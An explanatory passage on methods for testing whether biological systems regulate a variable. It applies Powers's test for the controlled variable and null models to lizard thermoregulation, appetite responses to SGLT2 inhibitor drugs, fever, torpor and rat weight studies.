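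The calculation works only because it uses the right leak for each system. An experimenter who assumed a leak of 1 in both would expect a variance of 4 in the unregulated system and get an S of −9, as good as the scores of Powers's best subjects. This mistake cannot happen in the cursor task, because the computer adds the handle's position to the disturbance and nothing else moves the cursor. Outside the laboratory, the experimenter has to measure the physical relationships that the computer sets in the cursor task.

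### Regulators, conformers and the slope between inside and outside

Comparative physiologists often plot an internal variable, such as an animal's body temperature, against the same variable in its environment. According to the British Chelonia Group, a tortoise and turtle society, an animal is a conformer if its body temperature rises one degree for every degree outside (a slope of 1) and a perfect regulator if its body temperature does not depend on the outside temperature (a slope of 0). Real animals can fall in between.

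The plot works best when the horizontal axis shows what the variable would be without regulation. Plotting x against the load gives a slope of 0.1 for both of the systems with identical records. Plotting x against the value where it would settle without control, which is the load divided by the leak, still gives a slope of 0.1 for the controller but gives 1 for the unregulated system. For a lizard, this means plotting body temperature against operative temperature instead of air temperature.

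Even then, inertia can produce a shallow slope. For example, a barrel of water might take 12 hours to close 63% of the gap between its temperature and that of its surroundings. If the outside temperature follows a smooth daily cycle, the barrel's temperature swings about 30% as much, and it lags so far behind that the slope over a day is only about 0.09. Judged by that slope alone, the barrel would seem to regulate its temperature better than many animals do. If we plot daily averages over a whole year instead, the slope rises almost to 1, because the barrel has time to follow the seasons. The constancy of *A. cristatellus* between January and August is therefore stronger evidence than constancy over one afternoon would be.

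Measurement errors flatten the slope too. If random errors in the outside temperature vary as much as the true temperature does, a perfect conformer has a slope of 0.5. A body temperature that varied widely for reasons unrelated to the outside temperature would also have a slope near zero, so the British Chelonia Group advises readers to look at the scatter and the confidence interval as well. The icefish has no slope to estimate because the temperature outside never changes.

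Whether a species regulates its temperature can also depend on its habitat. In open parkland, *A. cristatellus* warms up quickly in the morning and then stays at a fairly constant temperature, but in forest its temperature rises and falls with the air. Losos argues that travelling between patches of sun uses energy and exposes the lizard to predators, so when the patches are far enough apart, it does better to accept the temperature it gets.

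Blouin-Demers and Nadeau tested this idea on published data for 20 species of day-active lizards. If lizards regulate less when it costs more, their body temperatures should move away from the preferred range faster than the temperatures of the copper models do as habitats get worse. But the lizards' distance from that range hardly changed, so those in poor habitats were correcting more than those in good ones. The study compared different species, though, and the theory is about what one species does as its costs rise. The result doesn't overturn the observations on *A. cristatellus*, but it makes cost a less convincing general explanation for why an animal matches its null model.

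### Making a difference without aiming at a value

A reliable departure from a sound null model shows that the system affects the variable, but not that it regulates it toward a particular value. The room with the constant heater is an example. Suppose the temperature outside is 5, 10 and 15 degrees on three days, and people like a room at 19 to 21. An unheated room would be 9 degrees from that range on average. The heated room is always 10 degrees warmer than outside, so it is at 15, 20 and 25, which is about 2.7 degrees from the range on average. Its E is 0.70, although the heater never responds to anything.

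Using the slope or Powers's stability factor, S, prevents this mistake. The heated room's temperature still changes degree for degree with the outside temperature, so its slope is 1. Because the heater's output never varies, the expected and observed variances are equal and S is zero. A clearly negative S is better evidence, since it means the system's actions tended to oppose the disturbances.

Even so, the system may not be controlling the variable with the negative S. In another of Powers's experiments, people held constant some relation between the cursors, for example by keeping the first level with the fourth while both drifted up and down. Suppose the two disturbances are independent and each has a variance of 100. To keep the cursors level, the person has to move the handle with a variance of 50, and the first cursor's variance is then 50 instead of the expected 150. Its S is about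 −0.7, however long the run lasts, although the person does not care where that cursor goes.

Lizards pose the same problem. The Central American *Anolis limifrons* loses water quickly, and in the dry season it basks less and is cooler. Losos thinks it is probably saving water, but notes that it may instead be saving energy when insects are scarce. A comparison with copper models could show that the lizard was avoiding the sun, and a biologist might wrongly conclude that it was defending a lower temperature. *A. gundlachi* also stays out of open places at high elevations, although their temperature would suit it. Hertz attributes this to the risk of drying out.

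The preferred range helps here because it comes from a separate experiment. Researchers can light a laboratory chamber evenly and vary only its temperature, and an animal that still settles in one part of it is probably responding to warmth. If wild animals then stay closer to that range than the models do, temperature is a better candidate for what they are regulating. A match between preferred and field temperatures is weaker evidence when it comes from comparing species. Across nine West Indian anoles, preferred temperature ranged from 25.1 to 34.0 degrees and correlated strongly with body temperature in the wild. The lizards may be good at reaching the temperatures they prefer, or their preferences may have evolved to fit the places where they already lived. To find out which variable an animal is defending, a researcher has to disturb one candidate without disturbing the others, as Powers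 does in his test for the controlled variable.

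## Does effort change to cancel the disturbance?

In Powers's test for the controlled variable, the experimenter disturbs a variable and watches what the system does in response, as well as what happens to the variable. The steps are:

1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Choose a disturbance and predict how far it would move the variable if the system did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance, slowly enough for the system to keep up.
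4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the variable moves as far as predicted, try another guess.
5. If it moves much less, find out what opposed the disturbance and check that it was the system's own output.
6. Block that output, or stop the system from perceiving the variable. If the guess is right, control should fail.

Runkel's *Do it yourself* (2003) describes a version that needs only two rubber bands, a table and a friend. The players knot the bands together and each hooks a finger through one end. One player, the controller, tries to keep the knot over a mark on the table while the other, the experimenter, slowly moves their own end around.

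If the controller's finger stays still, or a peg takes its place, and the experimenter pulls six inches away from the mark, the knot should move three inches. When the controller is playing, the same pull barely moves the knot, because the controller pulls about six inches the other way.

A knot nailed to the table would be just as steady, but the controller's finger would not have to move, so steadiness alone does not show that the controller is holding the knot in place. Another system may also be opposing the disturbance. A flat in the middle of a heated building may stay warm all winter although its own heater never comes on, because the neighbours' heaters replace the heat it loses. Detecting this requires a record of the flat's own heater.

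Blocking one effector can mislead if the system has others. An animal that cannot shiver may huddle instead, so its temperature may hold steady even though shivering had been helping to maintain it. The experimenter has to check whether the other effectors are working harder.

To an onlooker, the player seems to be mirroring the experimenter's hand. Runkel's check is to hide first the hand and then the knot behind a piece of cardboard. A player who was copying the hand would do badly when it was hidden, while one who was controlling the knot would do badly only when the knot was hidden. Runkel reports that computer versions of the task give the second result. Powers found the same with four cursors. Control ended when he covered the cursor that the person was holding steady, and covering the others made no difference. This step helps rule out feedforward, which depends on sensing the disturbance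 rather than the variable.

If the knot moves exactly as far as predicted, that rules out control only under the conditions of the test. Runkel treats this result as infallible proof that no system is controlling the knot, but a distracted controller or a disturbance too fast to follow would produce it too. The same limit applies to the skinks that matched a random walk at some times of day.

### When the first guess is wrong

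People are bad at guessing what someone else is controlling. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a 32-second video of the rubber-band task in which both players held pens that left traces on a whiteboard, and asked what instruction the player on the left was following. None of the 102 viewers in the first study answered correctly. In an online study, only 13% of the 203 people who were new to the task did. Viewers often said the player was copying or mirroring the other one, or drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. Telling people to watch the knot hardly helped. Five of the 40 people told to do so answered correctly, compared with four of the 39 told to watch the pen.

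Willett and colleagues also built a computer model that controlled only the position of the knot. When they fed it the experimenter's movements, its movements correlated 0.98 with the real player's. The kangaroos can therefore be a by-product of holding a knot still. But a model that mirrored the experimenter's movements would probably have fitted almost as well, because with two identical bands, holding the knot still requires mirroring. Using bands of unequal stiffness would distinguish the two explanations. If the experimenter's band were twice as stiff, a player controlling the knot would have to move about twice as far as the experimenter, while a player mirroring the experimenter would move the same distance.

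The model fitted best when its target was slightly to one side of the dot. Willett and colleagues attribute this to the player's viewing angle, which made the knot seem to be over the dot when it was not. The player held the knot's apparent position steady.

*Just Following Instructions* (Marken, 2017) describes a demonstration in which the obvious guess about what a person is controlling is wrong, even though the person is trying to control it. The person uses a mouse to try to keep a coloured disk at a constant size, about a quarter of an inch across, while a computer disturbs it. Six grey disks surround the coloured one. While the grey disks stay the same size, the person holds the coloured disk fairly steady, so its size passes the test. When the grey disks start to grow and shrink, the coloured disk does too. In Marken's sample results, its size then varies nearly three times as much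 as before.

Marken concludes that the person is controlling the relation between the disk and its surroundings. The disk's size passed the test at first only because the surroundings were constant, so keeping the relation steady also kept the size steady. The changing grey disks separated these two possibilities, but the new one must also be tested, because the person might be holding any of three slightly different things constant: the ratio between the disks, the difference between them, or how large the coloured disk looks.

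In another of Runkel's games, the controller lays out four coins in a pattern and the experimenter tries to discover it by moving them. The controller corrects any move that breaks the pattern and ignores the rest. To win, the experimenter must name three moves that will bring a correction and three that won't. The second requirement is there to rule out guesses that are too broad. An experimenter who thinks every coin must stay where it is will correctly predict every correction, but will also predict corrections that never come. Players are often sure they have found a geometric shape when the coins are in order of date.

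### How much the effort reveals

In Powers's simplest experiment, a person used a handle to hold a cursor still against a disturbance that was visible only through its effect on the cursor. The handle's movements almost mirrored the disturbance, with a correlation usually above 0.99 in magnitude. The correlation between the handle and the cursor was usually below 0.1. A researcher looking for whatever correlated best with the person's behaviour would choose the disturbance, which the person could not see directly, and dismiss the cursor, which was the only means by which the disturbance could affect the person.

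Powers then changed the handle so that the same movement had up to three times as much effect on the cursor near the edges of the handle's range. Most people didn't notice the change and held the cursor as steadily as before. But a plot of their handle movements against the disturbance was now curved. The curve had the shape needed to compensate for the handle's new response, so it gave information about the equipment but almost none about the people.

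Effort is a poor measure of gain. In the running model with a load of 14, raising the gain from 9 to 99 cuts the load error to a tenth, but the effort grows by only 10%, from −3.6 to −3.96, because the weaker controller already cancels most of the disturbance. Measuring effort shows whether a system opposes a disturbance, but finding its gain also requires measuring the deviation that remains.

### Passive and active compensation

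Some compensation is passive. For example, as a body gets lighter, it uses less energy, which slows further weight loss. Only what the effectors do beyond this passive compensation is active and counts as compensatory effort.

Suppose someone loses 10 kilograms and then burns 400 kilocalories (kcal) less per day. If a similar person who had always been at the lower weight would burn 250 kcal less than this person originally did, the excess drop, which lower weight doesn't explain, is 150 kcal. This estimate depends on how accurately the null model predicts the passive drop. If the passive drop is really 350 kcal, the excess is only 50 kcal.

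In the running model, the leak a is passive and the gain K is active. A record of the variable gives only their sum, so the experimenter has to measure effort separately. Eating is a useful measure of effort because a smaller body does not automatically eat more. If people eat more as they lose weight, they are actively compensating, but this does not show whether the body stores a target.

### A drug that removes energy from the body

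A class of diabetes drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors makes the kidneys release glucose into the urine instead of returning it to the blood. This typically removes about 75 grams of glucose, or 300 kcal, a day (Rajeev, Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *No evidence of compensatory changes in energy balance*). The drug is therefore a sustained disturbance to body weight.

*How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?* (Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2016) used this disturbance to estimate the gain of human appetite. The data came from a 52-week placebo-controlled trial in which 153 patients took one of these drugs, canagliflozin. According to *Weight Loss Leads to Strong Increase in Appetite*, a summary from the US government's diabetes institute, NIDDK, another 89 people took a placebo, participants did not know which they were taking, and none was on a diet or exercise programme.

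Polidori and colleagues calculated what patients ate, rather than observing it, using a mathematical model that compared each patient's weight over time with the weight loss that the lost glucose should have caused. By this calculation, patients ate about 100 kcal a day more than at the start for every kilogram they had lost. Energy expenditure fell by less than a third of that amount. Weight loss slowed after about six months. The placebo group showed none of these changes.

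In the running model, a lasting load D shifts weight by D/(a + K). Suppose that for each kilogram of weight lost, expenditure falls by 30 kcal a day (a) and appetite rises by 100 kcal a day (K). Without the increase in appetite, a loss of 300 kcal a day would eventually lower weight by 300/30, or 10 kilograms. With it, weight falls by 300/130, or about 2.3 kilograms, and this remaining shift is a load error.

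An earlier analysis of a similar drug found a similar result. Ferrannini, Hach and colleagues (2015), in *Energy Balance After Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter 2 Inhibition*, studied 86 patients who took empagliflozin for 90 weeks. The patients lost about 3 kilograms, whereas the predicted loss was about 11, according to the review *Exploring the disconnect*. Ferrannini and colleagues calculated that the patients were eating 269 kcal a day more, an increase of 13%. That is about 90 kcal a day for each kilogram lost, close to the canagliflozin figure. But Arjun Sanghvi and Kevin Hall worked on both analyses, which used weight to infer intake, so the agreement is not an independent check on the method.

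The main risk is that if the model underestimates passive compensation, the fall in expenditure that comes with weight loss, it will overestimate the appetite response. The patients' weight determines only the sum of the two, about 130 kcal a day per kilogram lost in the example. If expenditure really fell by 60 kcal per kilogram, appetite would account for 70 instead of 100. For expenditure to explain the whole effect, it would have to fall by 130 kcal a day for every kilogram lost. That is more than three times what the 70-kilogram person in Speakman and colleagues' example burns per kilogram (12 megajoules a day, or about 41 kcal per kilogram). Overestimating the lost glucose would also inflate the appetite figure. If the drug removed 250 kcal a day instead of 300, the same weight loss would imply an appetite response of about 78 kcal per kilogram.

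Rajeev and colleagues looked for the extra eating directly and did not find it. They gave patients dapagliflozin, a third drug of this class, and a placebo for 12 weeks each, and analysed the results of 49 people. Near the end of each period, the patients ate a pasta lunch in the laboratory until they were comfortably full. They ate 433 grams on average with the drug and 428 with the placebo. Their appetite ratings, energy expenditure and brain responses to pictures of food did not differ either. Rajeev and colleagues conclude that something other than appetite, food intake or expenditure must explain why people lose less weight on the drug than expected. They describe the earlier calculations as hypothetical modelling that depends on a series of assumptions.

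However, the lunches don't contradict those calculations. The patients lost about 2 kilograms more with dapagliflozin than with the placebo, so they should have eaten about 200 kcal a day more, according to the canagliflozin estimate. That is roughly a tenth of their food, if they ate about as much as the empagliflozin patients. A tenth of the lunch is 43 grams. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in lunch size ran from 128 grams less with the drug to 139 grams more, so the trial could neither detect nor rule out an increase of 43 grams. Rajeev and colleagues acknowledge that the patients may have eaten differently outside the laboratory.

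Experiments on mice are more convincing, because researchers can measure everything the animals eat and can stop them from eating more. *Exploring the disconnect* describes mice that ate about 40% more on canagliflozin and did not lose weight, while mice given the drug and a fixed amount of food did. Fixing the amount of food blocked the effector, which is the last step of Powers's test, and the disturbance then had its effect.

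The same pattern may occur in people. Rajeev and colleagues summarise the 24-week SEESAW trial, in which patients took empagliflozin or a placebo, with or without a diet. Compared with the placebo, the drug lowered weight by an extra 1.8 kilograms among people who were not dieting and an extra 3.8 kilograms among those who were. One would expect this if dieters were suppressing the extra eating that otherwise offsets the drug. But the SEESAW researchers found no differences in reported appetite or in the gut hormones that affect it.

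Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition*, conclude that compensatory eating may depend on the circumstances and length of treatment, and is not an established general effect of these drugs. They also warn against treating calculated intake as measured intake. The mouse results make it likely that increased eating is at least part of the explanation in people. But the figure of 100 kcal per kilogram is a model's estimate, and confirming it would require measuring everything people eat for months.

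### Why a hidden disturbance is better evidence

People who know about a disturbance can respond to that knowledge instead of to the variable. Someone who has just run ten kilometres may eat a large dinner as a reward, even if the run did not change their appetite. Someone on a diet may stay hungry on purpose. Polidori and colleagues also applied their method to a weight-loss programme, and NIDDK reports that the participants ate more as time went on, but less than their increased appetite would predict. Their eating reflected both appetite and determination to lose weight. Overfeeding and underfeeding studies have the same problem when participants know they are eating an unusual amount.

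Predictable disturbances are a problem too. Powers first disturbed the cursor with smooth, regular waves. A critic suggested that people were memorising them. Someone who had memorised a wave and knew where it started could cancel it without looking at the cursor. Powers then switched to random disturbances and never used the same pattern twice.

Even if the patients don't notice the drug's effect, their bodies might detect it. Kim and colleagues describe how the loss of glucose lowers insulin and raises the production of ketones, which the body makes from fat. If a change like this increased appetite directly, patients would eat more whether or not they had lost weight, so the extra eating would be feedforward rather than a response to weight.

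Timing can help separate the two. The drug removes glucose from the start, so a direct response should also begin early, while a response to weight should grow as weight falls. The canagliflozin analysis fits a response to weight better, since the calculated intake rose in proportion to the weight lost. *Empagliflozin lessened cardiac injury and reduced visceral adipocyte hypertrophy in prediabetic rats* reports direct measurements. Treated rats lost more glucose than untreated ones from the first week, but did not eat significantly more until the fifth week or weigh significantly less until the seventh. With only six rats in each group, these dates show when the differences became large enough to detect, but don't establish whether eating or weight changed first.

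Stopping the drug after patients have lost weight would be a better test. A direct response to the loss of glucose should end soon after the glucose loss stops, while a response to the lost weight should continue until patients have regained it.

Some patients in the dapagliflozin trial may also have guessed that they were taking the drug, because the most common side effects included frequent urination and thirst. Rajeev and colleagues considered whether such patients had deliberately eaten less, but thought it unlikely because neither their appetite ratings nor their brain responses had changed.

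### When effort is costly

A system may oppose only part of a disturbance because opposing the rest would cost too much. Suppose it chooses its effort u to make the following sum as small as possible:

(x − r)² + cu²

The first term is the penalty for missing the target r, the second is the cost of the effort, and c sets how expensive effort is. Let x = d + u, which is where the running model comes to rest if its leak is 1. The sum is then (d + u − r)² + cu². It is smallest where its derivative with respect to u is zero:

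2(d + u − r) + 2cu = 0

This gives u = (r − d)/(1 + c), and therefore

x = (r + cd)/(1 + c)

With r = 10, d = 14 and c = 1/9, the effort is −3.6 and x is 10.4. If c, the penalty on effort, rises to 1, the effort shrinks to −2 and x moves to 12, though the target r is still 10. If the load d were 10, the effort would be zero and x would be 10, whatever the value of c.

Proportional control gave the same values with gains of 9 and 1. In this model, a penalty of c on effort has the same effect as a gain of 1/c, so experimenters cannot tell from one measurement whether a controller is weak or saving effort. They can find out by changing the penalty while keeping the disturbance fixed. When the price of electricity doubles, a thermostat keeps the room just as warm, but a person who pays the bill may let it cool.

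Powers discusses experiments in which an animal presses a lever several times for each pellet of food. An animal that perfectly controlled its supply at 60 pellets an hour would press 600 times an hour if each pellet took ten presses, and 1,200 times if each took twenty. If the experimenter also gave it 20 free pellets an hour, it would need to get only 40 by pressing. Powers notes that animals do press faster when each pellet takes more presses, and less when they get free food. But he adds that when each pellet takes very many presses, the effort becomes a disturbance.

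Adding a penalty for effort to this example changes the prediction. Suppose the animal still aims for 60 pellets an hour, but weighs the squared shortfall against a penalty of p²/900, where p is the number of presses an hour.

| Presses needed per pellet | Presses per hour | Pellets per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540 | 54 |
| 20 | 831 | 42 |
| 30 | 900 | 30 |
| 60 | 720 | 12 |

As the number of presses required per pellet rises, the animal works harder at first, then less hard. An experimenter who tried only 30 and 60 presses per pellet would see effort fall as the shortage grew, and might conclude that the animal was not defending its food supply, even though its food target is 60 throughout.

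Raymond Huey and Montgomery Slatkin applied this kind of reasoning to lizards in 1976. In their model, a lizard benefits from being near its best temperature, but moving between sun and shade takes energy and time and exposes it to predators. It should therefore regulate its temperature less where doing so takes more energy or time or is more dangerous. *Anolis cristatellus* seems to do this in forest, although the comparison of 20 lizard species did not show this pattern. A forest lizard that is as cool as a copper model may still have the same preferred temperature as one in open parkland. A researcher could test this by making regulation easier, for example by putting a heat lamp near the lizard's perch, and seeing whether the lizard warms itself to the temperature that parkland lizards maintain.

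## Has the target moved, or has the variable been pushed away from it?

A person with a fever and an overheated marathon runner may both have a body temperature of 39 degrees. While the fever is rising, the patient shivers and wants a blanket, whereas the runner sweats and wants shade. Imeri (2017), in *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, describes teaching medical students to use these signs to tell the two conditions apart. In a rising fever, the effectors act to warm the body, so the defended temperature must be higher than the current one. In overheating, which can end in heatstroke, they act to cool it, so the defended temperature is still below the current one and heat has pushed the body away from it.

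The running model, with its gain of 9, shows the same contrast. Raising the load from 10 to 19 moves x from 10 to 10.9. Raising the target from 10 to 11 instead, with the load still at 10, also moves x to 10.9. But the effort is −8.1 in the first case and +0.9 in the second, so its sign shows whether the system is resisting the change or producing it.

The order of events differs too. When the target rises to 11, effort jumps to 9 while x is still 10, then shrinks as x climbs. When the load rises, x moves first and the effort builds up in response. A menopausal hot flush follows the first pattern, since women sweat before their body temperature changes, and Mitchell and colleagues note that physiologists have explained this as a fall in the set point. A feedforward system can also act before the variable moves, but it keeps the variable where it was rather than moving it towards a new target.

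A single observation can mislead an observer about whether the target has moved. The teaching paper *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* says that the warming responses cease once a feverish body reaches its new temperature, so an observer who arrives then will see little shivering. *New Insights into the Role of Glutathione in the Mechanism of Fever* describes the patient sweating when the fever breaks, and at that point the patient looks like the runner. In the model, returning the target to 10 while x is still 10.9 gives an effort of −8.1, the same as the higher load did. The direction of effort shows only whether the target is now above or below the variable, so the observer needs a record from before the change to find out whether the target has moved.

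In *A pyrexic effect of FGF21 independent of energy expenditure and UCP1*, Zouhar, Janovska and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to FGF21, a hormone that makes mice warmer. Earlier researchers thought that FGF21 made the animals burn more energy than they could lose as heat. If so, the warming should be smaller in cool surroundings, where heat escapes more easily. Zouhar and colleagues tested mice at 14 to 32 degrees and found that the warming was larger in cool surroundings. They also gave the hormone to mice without UCP1, a protein that brown fat needs to produce extra heat. These mice produced no more heat than before, but still became warmer because they lost less of it. Their tails cooled, whereas an overheated mouse would be expected to lose more heat through its tail.

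Either a higher target or a higher gain could explain why the hormone warmed mice more in the cold. But it also warmed them at 30 degrees, where they had almost no cold to resist, and a higher target explains that better.

### Fever in animals that choose their temperature

Fish, amphibians and reptiles produce little heat, so they develop a fever by moving somewhere warmer. The effector is their choice of surroundings, which is easy to observe.

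Haddad, Soliman and colleagues (2023), in *Fever integrates antimicrobial defences, inflammation control, and tissue repair*, built a ring-shaped tank in which the water ranged from 16 to 26 degrees. Currents kept the temperature zones apart, and fish could swim freely between them. They infected five goldfish with a bacterium, injected five others with saline, and tracked each fish alone for two weeks. From the first to the eighth day, the infected fish chose water 2 to 3 degrees warmer than the saline group. After that, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

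The infected fish also swam more slowly and changed zones much less often. Five fish, tested separately, are unlikely to have all stopped at similar temperatures by chance, so sluggishness alone probably doesn't explain why they stayed in warm water. Injecting ketorolac, which blocks the production of fever-inducing prostaglandins, removed the preference for warmth. The fish were therefore responding to an internal signal similar to the one that produces fever in mammals.

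Evidence from other cold-blooded animals is more mixed. *When cold-bloods heat up* (Giacometti, Servino and colleagues, 2026) combined 101 comparisons between infected and healthy amphibians and reptiles, drawn from 47 studies. The body temperature of infected animals was higher by an average of 0.94 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.75). The estimate was 1.98 for amphibians and 0.78 for reptiles, but the reptile interval ran from −0.81 to 2.38, so these data do not establish a general fever response in reptiles. There were also signs of publication bias, which may have inflated the overall figure.

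The size of the response depended on the type of infection and the species' habitat. Bacterial infections raised temperature by 1.22 standard deviations, while the estimate for fungi was close to zero. Among animals from the wild, the warming was about 0.45 degrees greater for each extra degree of difference between day and night temperatures in the species' habitat. Infection may raise the target further in species from habitats with larger day-night differences, or those species may be better at reaching a raised target.

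An animal that does not warm up after infection may still have a higher target, if warm places are out of reach or staying in them would use too much water or energy. It can also be unclear whether the healthy baseline was a target. Healthy basking lizards often choose about the same temperature in the laboratory as they keep in the wild, which suggests that the laboratory choice reflects a target. Giacometti and colleagues warn that a healthy frog's temperature may instead reflect how it explores the apparatus or avoids the extremes. If so, a warmer infected frog has not necessarily raised its target, because it may not have been defending one before.

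### When a changing level is normal

Mrosovsky used the term rheostasis for regulation in which the body resists deviations from some level at any moment, but that level changes over time. Risvoll and colleagues quote Mrosovsky's view that "Change is not a failure of regulation, but an adaptive response". Fever is one example of rheostasis, and the daily rhythm of body temperature is often considered another. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the difference between the rhythm's peak and trough is usually less than 2 degrees in large wild mammals and nearer 3 in small mammals and birds.

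A regular change in the variable does not by itself establish rheostasis. An animal might be cooler at night because its target is lower or because it is asleep and producing less heat. A researcher could warm it slightly at night, to its daytime temperature. If it starts trying to lose heat, its target is lower at night. If it does nothing, or stops trying to keep warm only when it reaches its daytime temperature, the target has probably stayed the same.

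### When the effectors disagree

Inferring a target from the direction of effort is simple when all the effectors work in the same direction, but in rats that repeatedly breathe nitrous oxide (laughing gas), they don't. Rats cool down when they first breathe a high concentration. In an early experiment, they cooled by about 2 degrees and chose surroundings about 10 degrees cooler than usual, as they would if their target had fallen. After several sessions, however, the gas makes them warmer than normal.

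*Concentration-related metabolic rate and behavioral thermoregulatory adaptations to serial administrations* (Kaiyala and Ramsay, 2018) tested six concentrations from 0% to 75%, with 12 rats at each. Every rat had 12 three-hour exposures in a small chamber at 22 degrees. An implanted sensor measured core temperature, and the researchers calculated heat production from oxygen use. The table gives the changes from first session to last at the three highest concentrations, averaged over the first 90 minutes of exposure.

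| Nitrous oxide | Rise in core temperature | Rise in heat production |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.75 degrees | 0.24 watts |
| 60% | 1.47 degrees | 0.50 watts |
| 75% | 2.18 degrees | 0.63 watts |

Part of the last group's 2.18-degree rise only made up for the cooling in the first session, so the group ended up less than 2.18 degrees too warm.

Kaiyala and Ramsay then gave each rat one more exposure in a corridor that ranged from 8 to 38 degrees. If the rats' target had risen, they should have moved towards the warm end, but those on the two highest concentrations moved from places at 25 or 26 degrees to places at about 20 or 21. They were still warmer than the control rats for the first 90 minutes. In the second 90 minutes, the groups' changes in core temperature no longer differed reliably from the controls'.

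The rats produced more heat, as if their target were above their current temperature, but they also sought cooler places, as if it were below. If both responses are attempts to regulate temperature, no single target explains them. Kaiyala and Ramsay suggest that the rats' temperature settles at a "balance point" between these opposing influences.

But the extra heat may have been a side effect of movement or stress rather than an attempt to regulate temperature. In the corridor, nitrous oxide made the rats move around more, which produces heat. Once Kaiyala and Ramsay accounted for distance travelled, the differences between concentrations were no longer statistically significant. They also suspect that stress contributes to heat production. If the heat was a side effect, it was a disturbance, and a rat with a single, unchanged target would respond by seeking a cooler place.

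Movement is a less convincing explanation for the rise in the small chambers, where the rats could stand and rear but had little room to walk. Heat production there also increased from session to session. In the group's experiments with high concentrations, it first offset the cooling caused by the gas and then exceeded it, which could be a learned correction that had become too strong. The case against a single target is therefore stronger in the chambers than in the corridor, but Kaiyala and Ramsay measured the rats' choice of surroundings only in the corridor.

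Two earlier experiments by the group had similarly mixed results. Rats that had learned to overheat in surroundings fixed at 21 degrees stopped doing so once they could move somewhere cooler. Other rats could choose their surroundings from the first session and consistently chose cooler ones, but still came to overheat.

### Has the target changed, or the gain?

Even when the effectors agree, a new resting value can come from a change in load or gain rather than a new target. A graph of effort against the variable helps to separate these causes. In the running model, this graph is a straight line, u = K(r − x). A change in load moves the system along the line, a change in target shifts the line sideways, and a change in gain makes it steeper or flatter.

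A single measurement after the change can't show whether the target or the gain has changed, because many lines pass through one point. Suppose the environment turns cold, the load falls from 10 to 0, and the original system rests at 9. If an observer later finds it at 8 in the same cold, either its gain has fallen to 4 or its target has fallen to about 8.9. Both produce the same effort, so the observer can't tell them apart until the cold ends.

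| System | Resting value in the cold | Effort in the cold | Resting value at the original load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Gain reduced to 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Target reduced to 8.9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

*Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice* (Sunagawa and Takahashi, 2016) separated target from gain by measuring mice at several outside temperatures. In torpor, a hungry mouse saves energy by letting its body temperature and metabolism fall for minutes or hours. The researchers took food away for 24 hours from mice kept at 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 degrees, and measured their body temperature and oxygen use.

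In their model, a mouse loses heat at the rate G(T − A), where T is its temperature, A is the temperature outside and G measures how easily heat escapes. It produces heat at the rate H(R − T), where R is the target and H the gain. When the two rates are equal,

T = (GA + HR)/(G + H)

This is the same kind of weighted average as in the running model, so a lower gain lets T follow the outside temperature more closely.

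For each degree of cooling outside, body temperature fell by about 0.04 degrees in normal mice and 0.26 degrees in torpid mice. Sunagawa and Takahashi estimated that the gain had dropped by 91.5% and the target by only 3.79 degrees. At 12 degrees outside, the average minimum body temperature was 35.4 degrees in normal mice and 27.4 in torpid ones. The lower gain explains most of that 8-degree difference, so the difference alone overstates the fall in the target. When rough values from their estimates are put into the formula, reducing only the gain gives a body temperature of about 28 degrees, while reducing only the target gives about 32.

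The estimate of the target is much less certain than the measurements behind it, because it comes from extending the straight line to the temperature at which heat production would reach zero. The likely range for torpid mice was 30.9 to 34.7 degrees. The line also failed when the outside temperature was 8 degrees, as torpid mice were warmer and used more oxygen than it predicted. *Hot take on a cool topic* (Ambler, Pickering and Swoap, 2026) describes mouse torpor as a large cut in heat production together with a lower defended minimum temperature. In hibernating marmots, according to *Turn it off and on again*, both the gain and the target seem to fall.

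### Rereading the rats with brain lesions

Wirtshafter and Davis reinterpret the rats with damage to the hypothalamus using a system in which weight settles at s/h, the drive to eat divided by the strength of the feedback from weight. Suppose a healthy rat has a drive of 400 and a feedback strength of 1, so it settles at 400 grams. If damage to the lateral hypothalamus raises h to 1.25, the rat settles at 320 grams. If someone then overfeeds it to 350 grams, the feedback is 1.25 × 350 = 437.5, which exceeds the drive, so the rat loses weight until it returns to 320. The rat appears to be defending a lower target, although only the strength of the feedback has changed.

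A lower target could also bring the rat to 320 grams, since it is equivalent to reducing the drive from 400 to 320. A richer diet could distinguish a lower target from stronger feedback. If the diet adds 100 to the drive, a rat with stronger feedback gains 80 grams, while a rat with a lower target gains 100, as a healthy rat does. This assumes that the diet appeals equally to all the rats, which researchers would have to check.

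In rats that are obese after ventromedial damage, the feedback could instead be weaker. If h falls to 0.8, the rat settles at 500 grams, and food that tastes bad enough to reduce its drive from 400 to 320 brings it back to 400 grams. Geary reports the view that a set-point model cannot readily explain this sensitivity to taste. That seems too strong, because bad-tasting food would also shift the weight a long way in a set-point model with low-gain proportional control. The finding counts mainly against a raised target that the rat defends strongly.

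Wirtshafter and Davis extended their explanation to the weight changes of hibernation, migration and pregnancy. These changes look like rheostasis, a regulated shift in the set point, but hormones or the season could produce them by altering the strength of the feedback or adding a constant to the drive. Altering the feedback would also change how the animal responds to disturbances, whereas adding a constant to the drive is equivalent to setting a new target.

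### A set point that drifts with the load

The moving set point that Risvoll and colleagues proposed for blood sodium comes from their work on simple chemical controllers. In one of these, a substance called A is the controlled variable. A second, E, causes more A to flow in. E forms at a constant rate, and A speeds up its removal. A simplified version of their equation is

dE/dt = k − vAE/(m + E)

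where k is the rate at which E forms, v is the maximum strength of its removal, and m determines how much the removal slows down when E is scarce. E stops changing when

A = (k/v)(1 + m/E)

If m is zero, the system has integral control, and A rests at k/v however large the disturbance. If m is greater than zero, A's resting value depends on E, which depends on the load. For instance, if k/v is 10 and m is 1, A rests at 15 when E is 2 and at 11 when E is 10.

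If the set point is fixed at 10, the error here varies between 1 and 5. Risvoll and colleagues prefer to describe the set point itself as moving between 11 and 15. In their sodium model, salt intake ranges from the equivalent of 500 to 2,300 milligrams of sodium a day, and sodium concentration rises from 0.135 to 0.145 moles per litre over that range. Intake more than quadruples while the concentration rises by about 7%.

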